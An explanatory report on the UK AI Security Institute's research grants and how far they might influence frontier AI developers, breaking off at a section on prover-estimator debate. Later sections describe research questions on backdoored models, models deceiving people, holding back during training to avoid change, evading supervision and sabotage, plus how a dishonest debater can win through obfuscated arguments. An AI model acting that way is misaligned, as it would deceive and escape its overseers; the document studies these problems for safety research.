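# The UK AI Security Institute's research grants and their influence on AI safety research

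## The AI Security Institute and what a grant can do without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government research body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. It has no legal power over the companies that build those systems. Since 2024 it has also paid researchers outside government to work on problems it considers important, through the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. Some of that research could matter to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But developers don't have to use it, so the grants might change what these companies do, or they might mainly shape research in universities and nonprofits.

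### Where the institute sits

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, and leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, agreed to partner with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced that April and backed with an initial £100 million. In the founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers asked it to evaluate advanced AI systems, drive basic safety research and help companies, governments, academics and the public share information.

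The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, explained the change to Parliament as technology secretary. Kyle wrote that the institute focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it did not decide what counts as bias or police free speech. He also allowed that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. This matters because the largest grant programme pays for research on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what people intend and stay under human oversight, and that research would fit badly in a remit limited to criminals and hostile states.

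The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then broke up the department and moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's page on the government website now places it there, but its own homepage still names the old department. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

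In a description of itself that predates the move, the AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and more than £15 million for grants. The grant figure is a total, not a yearly amount, so grants are the smaller part of what the institute does.

### What it cannot do

Ministers said at the start that the institute "is not a regulator". It does not certify any system as safe, and it is not responsible for decisions to release one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also acknowledged that the institute's research and testing would depend on access to frontier systems, which companies had pledged to give and could presumably stop giving. Two years later the arrangement had not changed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan (2025), described the testing of more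 than 30 models as "voluntary collaboration" with their developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the goodwill of the companies it examines, and they consider its access to unreleased models under threat.

An earlier ministerial statement to the UK Parliament had promised a stronger role for the institute and binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the minister was still defending voluntary testing while declining to rule out a law. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in UK policy.

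A body without legal powers can still get results. In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But that June, a peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had released a model even though the institute had found ways around its safeguards (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both cases concern testing, which has an advantage over grants because it gives a company specific information about its own product shortly before launch, when the company has an obvious reason to care. A grant produces a method or finding that nobody at the company may have asked for.

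### Why pay outsiders at all

The institute employs its own researchers, but in 2023 ministers gave a reason for it to fund other people's research too. They wrote that evaluations might have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk, so testing alone would not be enough. The institute would also conduct and support safety research, concentrating on work that industry and academia could not or did not take forward. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added that academics and civil society are too often shut out of advanced AI development, and that the institute should help to bring them in.

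In the October 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist and a former leader of safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued that safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI itself. Irving thought that every existing technical approach still had conceptual or empirical milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it with confidence, and that researchers had known about many of the problems for years. Most people at AI companies mean well, in Irving's view, but market forces constantly press them to put speed before caution. Irving added that risky actions are much easier to avoid when there are many safe ones to choose from. The essay is about working for the institute, not about grants, but this last point is probably the best short case for them. Funded research can create more safe options, and a company in a hurry is more likely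 to take one that others have already worked out.

In November 2026, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

A more practical reason to give grants is that they can reach people who would never join the British civil service, where the institute pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The Challenge Fund accepts applications from abroad, and the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists bridging the gap between the institute and academic researchers as one of the fund's aims. But the institute's own staff can examine models before release and have some view of how companies develop them. An outside team often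 has neither advantage, and may spend a year solving a version of the problem that developers no longer face.

### The three programmes

The Systemic Safety Grants were the institute's first scheme. Systemic AI safety means reducing harm by strengthening the institutions and infrastructure in which AI is used, such as hospitals or energy grids, rather than by changing the model. The Challenge Fund covers a wider range of open questions in AI safety and security. The Alignment Project is the largest scheme, partly because companies, foundations and other governments contribute to it. The figures below come mainly from the grants page and the institute's dated list of announcements.

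| Programme | Launch | Announced sum | Size of grant | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024; applications opened in October 2024 | £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 (April 2025) |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | No total on the grants page | £50,000 to £200,000 | No count on the grants page |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million (as of February 2026) | At most £450,000 on average | 60 (February 2026) |

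The average for the Alignment Project is £27 million divided by 60, or £450,000. The true figure may be lower, since some of the total may pay for other things.

### Soft influence and additionality

Soft influence means changing what others do through money, evidence, advice or relationships, without legal compulsion. On its homepage, the AI Security Institute describes working with researchers, developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". Grants are only one of the ways it does this, so their effect is hard to isolate. Suppose a developer starts using a new way of monitoring its models, and in the previous year the institute tested those models, advised the company's staff and funded a university group that works on monitoring. The grant might have been the main reason for the change, or it might have played no part.

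Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the grant. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so additionality has to be estimated from comparisons, timing and the testimony of the people involved. The Challenge Fund makes additionality a condition of entry by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is a sensible rule, but applicants have a strong incentive to claim that they meet it, and some would no doubt have found the money elsewhere.

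The rule also covers only half of the problem. A grant changes a developer's conduct only if the research depends on the grant and the developer's decision depends on the research. A university team may produce a technique it could not have afforded to develop without the grant, while the company's engineers reach much the same technique by themselves. The research is then fully additional but has no effect on the company. If the company would have reached the technique two years later, the grant has brought it forward by two years, which is a long time in a field that moves this fast.

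### Four routes to a developer

A grant influences a developer most directly when the developer uses a funded method or finding to train, test or release a model. Good evidence of this would be a safety report or published code that names the funded work, together with some sign that the company was not already doing the same thing. An engineer's account of why the team changed its practice would be better still. Publications are much weaker evidence, since a paper can win a prize and gather citations without any developer running its code. Citations by a developer's own researchers prove little more, because people cite plenty of work they do not use. Use by other organisations can also mislead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with evaluation tools that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted, but a funded project could match that achievement without changing anything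 at OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies also keep much of their work private, so they may use a method without leaving any public trace. For that reason, and because the Alignment Project announced its first awards only in February 2026, silence from developers by December of that year would count only slightly against the grants.

A grant can also influence a developer that hires the researchers it supported or asks their advice. Good evidence of this would be a former grant holder working at the company on the funded problem, or advising on a particular model, followed by a change that colleagues attribute to that person. A list of former grant holders with jobs at famous companies would not be enough, because developers recruit capable machine learning researchers anyway, and a grant holder may end up in a team that has nothing to do with safety. Even when a hire does lead to such a change,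 public research suffers if it empties the university group that the grant was supposed to build. Irving also pointed out that technical safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress in general. Irving thought this trade-off was worth making in many cases, but was uneasy about it.

The route through rules and standards is longer. Governments or standards bodies would have to build funded research into a requirement, and developers would then have to change their practices to meet it. Only the last step could involve compulsion, and everything before it is soft influence. This route became more plausible in the autumn of 2026. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out practices that could later inform formal standards, but stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements".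 On the same day Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The following month the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and asked companies to work with the institute on them.

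Crediting a grant with any such standard would require tracing a particular provision back through its drafts to a funded result, and then finding a developer that changed its practice to comply. A mention in a consultation or a summit declaration is far from sufficient evidence. A standard that describes what the leading companies already do is also far from sufficient, though it might still bind a less careful competitor.

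Finally, co-funding may tie a developer more closely to the institute. A company that puts money, computing time or staff into a joint programme meets the institute's researchers regularly and has a stake in the results. It might then share more about its models or listen more readily to advice. Evidence of this would have to be something the company gives only after joining, such as earlier access to a model, internal data or a commitment to try out the funded methods. Comparing the company with developers that stayed out would also help. Access by itself is a poor measure, because companies had pledged it in 2023, before the grant programmes existed, and ties grow through other channels too. In December 2025, for example, the AI Security Institute announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

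A company's logo on the programme's website shows that the company was willing to be seen there, which takes little effort and helps its reputation. It doesn't show that the institute has influenced the company. The companies may even influence the institute, which needs their goodwill to test their models. That makes it awkward to disappoint a co-funder that also controls access when choosing which research to fund.

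## May 2024 to mid-2025: the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the digital secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the institute's first grant scheme, which offered £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety, as Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* later reported. In AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, published on 22 May, the institute explained that it had so far studied how people might misuse AI models and how models might cause harm by accident. But the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model, and the institute wanted researchers to start studying these before more advanced models arrived. It planned about 20 exploratory grants and said it would later invite bids for more substantial projects.

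Applications opened on 15 October, after a change of government. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the institute ran the scheme with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both part of the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation. The first phase had £4 million, and Computer Weekly reported that the rest of the £8.5 million would follow in later phases. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, presented the grants as a way to build the public trust needed for faster adoption of AI.

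Each project lead had to work for a UK organisation, such as a university, business, charity or public body, but up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. The institute received more than 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, and an expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed those before the institute chose 20, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The official listing, AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants*, set a start date of 5 February 2025 and a length of 12 months for the projects, but the institute did not announce the awards until April.

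### Systemic safety and model safety

*Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, published by AISI, used AI-generated misinformation to show applicants what "systemic" meant. The institute ruled out projects focused on the model, such as finding better ways to fine-tune it (train it further on selected examples) so that more of what it writes is true. It welcomed research into how people can come to trust legitimate digital content even though AI output is often unreliable.

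The two remedies need different people to act. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write a false news story about a terrorist attack. Better fine-tuning might have stopped the chatbot from writing it, but normally only the developer can make that change to a commercial model, and the user could switch to another model. A reliable way for readers to check a story's source would help whichever model wrote it, but it wouldn't change the chatbot, and newspapers, platforms and readers would have to adopt it. By excluding the first kind of research, the institute excluded much of what a developer could most easily have used.

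In an October 2024 post, AISI applied the same division to cybersecurity. Its tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much a model could help an attacker, while systemic research studies how vulnerable critical infrastructure would be to such an attack and how to reduce that vulnerability. This might include using AI for defence.

In the call, the institute suggested problems in ten areas, including education, the courts, farming and emergency services, and asked applicants to think about the next two to five years. Some suggestions applied to all ten areas. One was to study what happens when many infrastructure companies rely on AI, then act on its mistakes or are unprepared when it suddenly stops working. Another was to help insurers price AI risks, including rare catastrophes.

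### What the money paid for

Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. The other three went to the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the company Newtons Tree, and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. None of the organisations was a frontier developer. The AI Security Institute had hoped to fund groups it had "little awareness" of. It may have done so, but it also made three awards to teams led from Oxford and one to the Turing Institute, which it had already named as a partner in the programme.

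One project, PRIV-LOC, has published results that directly concern frontier developers. Researchers at Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology lead the project, which studies AI models that can work out where someone took a photograph. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 such models, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They removed location data from the images, asked each model to guess the place and its coordinates, and measured the distance between the guess and the true location.

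On pictures that resemble social media posts, most of which contain some text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% within one kilometre of where they were taken, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed 60%. The best model that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36%. The models did far worse on street-view images from around the world, and GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% of those within 100 kilometres. This pattern worried Grainge and colleagues because a model that is better at locating people's holiday photos than ordinary roads is more useful to stalkers than to disaster relief teams.

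The models also differed in how often they answered. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable location 61.4% of the time, largely because it refused, whereas GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, almost always gave one. A developer could learn something from that comparison, but the paper contains no remedy that a developer could install. It calls for safeguards, more transparent models and better protection for users, but doesn't specify who should provide them.

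The grant probably expanded research that was already under way, though it is hard to tell how much of this work depended on it. Some of the same researchers had posted a paper on geolocation for robots in January 2025, before the grants were due to start, and the team also credits a second public programme, Responsible AI UK. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper by other academics on protecting photographs from this kind of inference, cites the study.

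The Turing Institute's project was about AI-generated falsehoods during attacks, riots and wars. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, gave some early findings to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users and officials on both sides shared synthetic images and videos, mostly to exaggerate their own military success. Grok, X's built-in chatbot, then described several of the fake videos as real. Stockwell suggested that Meta consider building fact-checking into its apps, as the messaging service LINE had done in Taiwan. The proposal was practical because Meta had already run a similar service on WhatsApp during India's 2024 elections, but for the same reason, little of the credit would have belonged to the grant if Meta had later expanded the service.

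The team's full report, published in February 2026, found at least 15 major crises in which AI had helped to spread false information, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. One was the aftermath of the Southport murders of 2024, when a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reported that whoever set up the site had used a service that advertised AI-generated content as a source of passive income. The researchers concluded that advertising money deserved more attention and asked the communications regulator, Ofcom, to address the problem in a consultation on fraudulent advertising. They also wanted the government to plan for such crises, with clear protocols for responding while events are moving fast, according to Horton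 (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*.

The researchers also recommended that chatbot companies display a warning during major incidents that users cannot rely on a chatbot's fact-checking. They had good reason, because Grok had called a genuine police video fake and the false claim had drawn two million views. The warning would be easy to add, but neither the Turing Institute nor the AI Security Institute could make companies add it.

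The institute's announcement gives little more than titles and names for other projects, but some of these are informative. The Health and Safety Executive's science centre and a partner, Emlyn Square, are studying safe AI in high-hazard environments. Because the regulator itself holds the grant, a useful finding would easily reach people who can instruct the operators of dangerous sites. At Nottingham, Carl Macrae is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, much as investigators do after an air accident.

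A few projects are close to the line the institute drew between models and systems. Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford are working on how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer by themselves. A developer could use such a method before releasing an agent. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, are studying how AI should handle hard choices. The institute lists their work under improvements to AI decision theory that would make systems choose more safely. Such improvements are hard to distinguish from changes to the model. Two other teams, at Edinburgh and King's College London, study how agents cooperate and compete. Of the systemic grants, these would be the most likely to alter a developer's product, if any did.

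### Who would have to act on it

Most of the programme was aimed at other people. The right-hand column below is inferred from the project titles and the institute's short descriptions of its themes.

| Project | Lead organisation | Who could act on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of language models in clinical use | Newtons Tree | Hospitals and health regulators |
| AI as a guide for investment strategies | University of Edinburgh | Banks, investment firms and financial regulators |
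| Safe AI in high-hazard environments | Health and Safety Executive | Site operators and the regulator itself |
| AI agents in judicial decisions | Ulster University | Courts and the legal profession |
| Synthetic data in the development of self-driving vehicles | Coventry University | Vehicle makers and transport regulators |
| AI agents in telecoms | University of Leeds | Network operators and Ofcom |
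| Skills to counter AI risks at work | Queen Mary University of London | Employers and trade unions |

None of the 20 titles mentions energy, although ministers had named energy services as a priority when they opened the call. Energy companies might still benefit from the work on hazardous sites.

These organisations can't change how a frontier model works. A hospital can decide which tasks to give to a language model, train its staff to check the answers and stop using the product. It can also ask the supplier for better evidence of safety, though a regulator asking on behalf of every hospital would be in a stronger position. This gives the hospital some influence over the developer, but only a little, because it accounts for a tiny part of the developer's sales and may buy its software from an intermediary that builds on a frontier model. A developer could satisfy such a customer by changing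 one product or one contract, without changing how it trains its next model.

It would be unfair to call this a failure of the programme. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants, AISI wrote that the competition was for research that would help society manage the changes AI might bring, "instead of focusing on the safety of models themselves". It had separate staff and funding for work on models. AISI expected governments and others to use the results, and its main criteria for success in the first phase were that the projects identify promising directions for larger grants and lead to a shared understanding of the field. On those terms, a grant that gives the Health and Safety Executive a better inspection method has succeeded even if no one at OpenAI knows about it.

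A stronger argument is that the institute cannot compel developers, so it makes sense to spend some money on protections that do not need their consent. A hospital that double-checks AI advice is safer whether the advice comes from a careful company, a careless one or a model that anyone can download. The precaution will probably still be useful when the hospital changes supplier.

This works less well where the people at risk cannot practically protect themselves. Few people could remove every clue to their whereabouts from the photographs they have shared, and a stalker will not choose a safer tool. Having the model refuse such requests is a far simpler protection, at least when developers keep control of their models. The PRIV-LOC results are therefore awkward for a programme that left model-focused remedies to others. The researchers were well placed to show the danger, but the quickest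 partial remedy was up to companies that had no part in the project.

### The larger phase that was supposed to follow

The institute planned to follow the first 20 grants with "future rounds with more substantial awards", according to the text of its call, which the Cambridge research centre C2D3 circulated as *Seed grant*. It told applicants it expected to draw on the first projects when deciding what to fund next, and would release more information about the second phase later.

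Twenty grants of at most £200,000 each total at most £4 million, which leaves at least £4.5 million of the sum Donelan announced. There appears to be no official record that the institute spent the remainder on systemic safety, and it has apparently published no second call or second list of projects. A later version of its grants page, copied by the grant-search service Granted AI, mentions only the "first 20 projects", which suggests that more were planned, but it lists all the institute's programmes as closed to applications.

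BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, gives a contrary account in an update to its post *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*. According to the update, the department confirmed in July 2025 that it would award another £4 million to £4.5 million, with a call for proposals in October and decisions by early 2026. The claim deserves little weight because no official announcement seems to support it, and a public call for research proposals would be hard to miss.

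The money may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which was worth £5 million, close to the missing amount, and had societal resilience as one of its subjects. However, ministers described the fund as "fresh funding", and nothing public connects the two budgets. The second phase may instead have lost funding when the institute's priorities changed, or the £8.5 million may always have been a maximum that depended on later decisions.

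Whatever happened to the money, the lack of a visible second phase matters more than the sum involved. A 12-month seed grant gives a team time to describe a problem and try out an idea. The PRIV-LOC paper, for example, carefully measured the risk and was published within the year, but it did not include a tested remedy. The larger grants were supposed to turn the best of this work into something a hospital or regulator could use. If the institute never awarded them, it fell short by one of its own criteria, because the first phase was supposed to find directions for a second.

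### The Challenge Fund, step by step

Ministers launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the institute changed its name and before it announced the systemic awards. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* put the total at £5 million. At £50,000 to £200,000 per grant, this would fund 25 to 100 projects. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply, whereas the systemic grants had required a British lead.

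Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience as the four priority areas. Safeguards are protections meant to stop people from misusing a model. Control research is about how humans can monitor an AI system and intervene even when it acts autonomously. Societal resilience was closest to the subject of the earlier grants, since it covered failures and misuse of AI in settings such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids. The institute also accepted proposals on other questions about the safe and secure development of AI.

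Applicants first submitted a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest, a short outline of the project. The institute allowed itself 12 weeks to choose a shortlist. It then assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", a staff member who worked with them on the full application for about four to six weeks. The funding decision could take another 12 weeks, so applicants could wait about 30 weeks for an answer. Successful projects would start within four weeks after an agreement was signed. In its press release, the government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, about as long as the first stage alone could take.

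Under the original terms, the institute paid only at the end of the project, once it had approved a final evaluation report. It might agree to pay in parts as a team reached particular milestones, but either way the team had to cover its costs before being paid. A large university can usually do that, but a small charity with two researchers on its payroll may not be able to.

In June 2025 AISI changed the terms, evidently because applicants had complained. By then it had received more than a hundred applications. It would now pay monthly, still in arrears, to ease the pressure on smaller organisations. It published guidance on which costs it would cover, since many applicants had found the budgets confusing. It also revised its list of priority areas to match its own research agenda more closely, and told applicants to read the new version before applying.

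The research sponsor might also have helped make the fund's additionality rule effective. Someone who spends several weeks working on a proposal with the applicants can find out what other funding they have applied for and whether they have already begun the work. But a sponsor who has helped write a proposal may also want it to succeed.

Nobody outside the institute can easily check how well this worked, because there appears to be no public list of the awards. The official notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, shows that applications closed on 1 August 2025. It was last edited on 27 October and lists no winners. It gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and end of the work, so that entry may be only a placeholder. For the institute's systemic awards, by contrast, anyone can look up the title, leaders and organisations of all 20 projects. Without the same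 information about the Challenge Fund, an outsider can't compare a project with the team's earlier work, as is possible with PRIV-LOC, or look for its results in a developer's safety report.

### The change of themes in 2025

The new name took effect while the institute was considering the systemic applications, but it seems to have had little effect on those grants. In April 2025 the institute still funded work on trade union training, AI in local government, and the privacy risks of smart glasses and other wearable devices. These projects addressed the broad social questions of the October 2024 call, and were not an obvious fit for a body that had just redefined itself around crime and national security.

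The change is much clearer in the Challenge Fund. Ministers presented the fund as part of the institute's "renewed security focus", and UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* also linked it to the change of name. Education, the labour market and the courts each had their own heading in the systemic call, but none was among the new priorities. Projects on these subjects might still have fitted under societal resilience, but they now had to compete with research on cyber-attacks and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

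The renaming explains only part of the difference. Three of the four new areas (safeguards, control and alignment) concern AI models themselves or how people supervise them. Less than five months earlier, the systemic call had ruled out direct work on models. The institute was therefore moving towards frontier AI research in general as well as towards security. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said at the launch that aligning AI systems and keeping them under human oversight were two of the main open questions in technical AI safety. The Alignment Project, which made its 60 awards in February 2026, went much further in this direction.

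The move from systems to models made the institute's grants more relevant to the developers. A better method of detecting when a model is trying to evade supervision might be very useful to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but it is of little use to a bank.

### How far the institute could steer the research

The institute made the final choice of projects in the systemic scheme, but it gave up much of its control over the earlier stages. It set a wide scope because it wanted academics, charities and entrepreneurs to tell it which problems mattered. Outside reviewers then decided which applications reached the panel, so an applicant with an unfamiliar idea had to convince them before the institute. The institute had also reserved the right to shortlist partly at random, though it has not said whether it did so.

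During a project, the team had to attend regular meetings, present its work in progress and stay in contact with programme officers. The researchers kept the intellectual property, but in return they had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. Developers benefit from the open-source condition as much as anyone, since a company can use the code without permission or payment.

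The Challenge Fund gave the institute more control than the Systemic Safety Grants at almost every stage. AISI chose the priority areas and later brought them closer to its own research plans, and its staff helped shape the full proposals. In its description of the fund, AISI did not mention an outside panel like the one that judged the systemic applications. Successful teams had to report on their progress and spending and received their money afterwards, which gave them a good reason to keep the institute satisfied.

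This closer involvement lets a sponsor who has seen how current models fail warn an outside team that its problem is out of date. But it also exposes the institute to fewer ideas that differ from its own. If its researchers have misjudged which problems are important, they will tend to choose proposals that make the same mistake and then reinforce it when they help write them. Peer reviewers also follow fashions, but a group of more than 150 is less likely to share the same one.

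Under both schemes, the institute had control over the researchers it funded but not over AI developers. The Challenge Fund could still influence developers indirectly, because the institute told applicants that it might use their methods in its own tests of AI models. A company may find an academic paper easier to ignore than a government tester who has used the paper's method to break its new model. The company might then fix the weakness without learning that a grant had paid for the method.

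## Spring and summer 2025: the research agenda behind the Alignment Project

On 6 May 2025 the institute published a research agenda covering all its work, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The next day its alignment team, posting as UK AISI on a forum for alignment researchers, explained how it would choose its research problems and whom it wanted to work on them. The team began by saying that no known technical method for stopping AI systems from autonomously causing serious harm would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

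The team thought alignment already had enough open problems for ten times as many theorists. But most people with the right skills worked in other fields, so the team planned to restate parts of alignment as problems those fields would recognise, and to pay specialists to solve them. The Alignment Project, which opened for applications on 30 July, let the institute do this on a much larger scale.

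### Finding the gaps in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases. By May 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to writing them for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to writing comparable documents, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The institute was organising its agenda around documents that developers already expected to produce, which gave the research it funded a possible way to influence their decisions.

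The team sketched safety cases before there was enough evidence to support them. Each sketch started with a claim a developer would like to defend, such as that an AI system will not sabotage the research it carries out. The team repeatedly split this claim into smaller ones until a proof, an experiment or a measurement could support each one. They then looked for the claims that still lacked support. Some of these were questions in existing fields such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. A complexity theorist can work on such a question without first mastering the rest of the argument.

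Pfau (2025) had presented this plan that April in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, as a way for researchers to work on many pieces in parallel. The team also hoped the plan would correct a bias in the field. They thought researchers chose problems that were elegant or easy to test, and neglected others that the whole argument needed, because they had trouble seeing how their projects depended on one another.

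One of the pieces was "eliciting bad contexts", which means using information inside a model to construct situations in which it would misbehave. People who study the inner workings of models can attempt this without explaining everything a model computes. Those designing supervision methods can assume that someone will solve it and work on their own part.

The team decided to start with honesty. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people, and an honest system could tell its users whether a proposed plan was dangerous. Honesty also seemed easier to define precisely than good values. UK AISI wanted to support claims about honesty with "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will produce a certain property given enough resources such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team saw these as a compromise between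 tests on current models, which might not justify trust in much stronger ones, and full mathematical verification of a neural network, which might be impossible in practice.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how alignment researchers have adapted the safety case. Engineers in established industries use safety cases throughout a product's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers mostly use them to justify a system after its developer has built it. The criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who also specify how to train the system, where to run it and how to keep correcting it in use. But they analyse only one of the three dangers they identify fully, so a developer that relied on their sketch would still have most of the hazard analysis to do.

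### The eleven areas

The Alignment Project invited proposals in the eleven areas listed in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which run roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The table gives one simplified question from each area.

| Area | A question for researchers |
|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | Can further training remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave? |
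| Computational complexity theory | On which problems can a weak but trusted checker provably get correct answers from a stronger system that it does not trust? |
| Economic theory and game theory | If people know that a model is trying to deceive them, what rules would lead it to reveal more? |
| Probabilistic methods | How likely is a dangerous behaviour that is too rare to show up in ordinary tests? |
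| Learning theory | Can theory detect when training has settled on a solution that is only locally the best? |
| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Do models hold back during training so that it will not change them? |
| Cognitive science | Does it help to give people longer to judge AI answers, if they then judge fewer of them? |
| Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) | Do ways of detecting lies in a weaker model still work on a stronger one? |
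| Benchmark design and evaluation | How can researchers build high-stakes settings in which to test safety measures? |
| Methods for post-training and elicitation | Can training for consistent answers, without human labels, correct a model that starts out misaligned? |
| AI control | How can a developer limit the harm from a model that it does not trust? |

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* shows how the institute turned alignment problems into questions that researchers in other fields could start on right away. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker might do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. Nobody should assume that about a powerful AI system, so the institute asked economists what the best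 arrangement would be without that assumption.

In its launch post, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrated. It also warned readers that more detail on a topic did not mean the topic was more important. Many of the questions were about debate because its staff and collaborators had worked on it, and applicants were free to propose something else.

### How debate works

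Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can tell which answer is right. Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then his colleagues at OpenAI. It is meant to solve a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train models partly by having people reward good answers, and this stops working when people can no longer recognise them.

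Suppose a company is training a model to make large changes to a program, and nobody has time to check every line. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how one system could write the change while another looks for mistakes. The critic says that a particular function returns the wrong value, and the writer defends the function step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The writer cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the company's live software uses a different version. A person can quickly check which version is in use and reward whichever system was right, without understanding the whole change.

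In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest abilities can settle questions whose full proofs would be far too long to read. But real systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that. Beth Barnes described how in 2020, after experiments at OpenAI with human debaters.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a huge number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both can run a fast test that shows it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime anyway, divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for such numbers. It therefore has to challenge one of the intervals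 more or less at random. The dishonest debater then divides that interval in the same way, and the debate will probably end with a small claim that happens to be true.

This is an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. If such arguments win, training will reward them. An earlier proposal by some of the same researchers avoided the problem by making the debater write out its whole argument in a form that people could judge, but this gives up most of the savings that made debate attractive.

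### What prover-estimator debate proves and assumes

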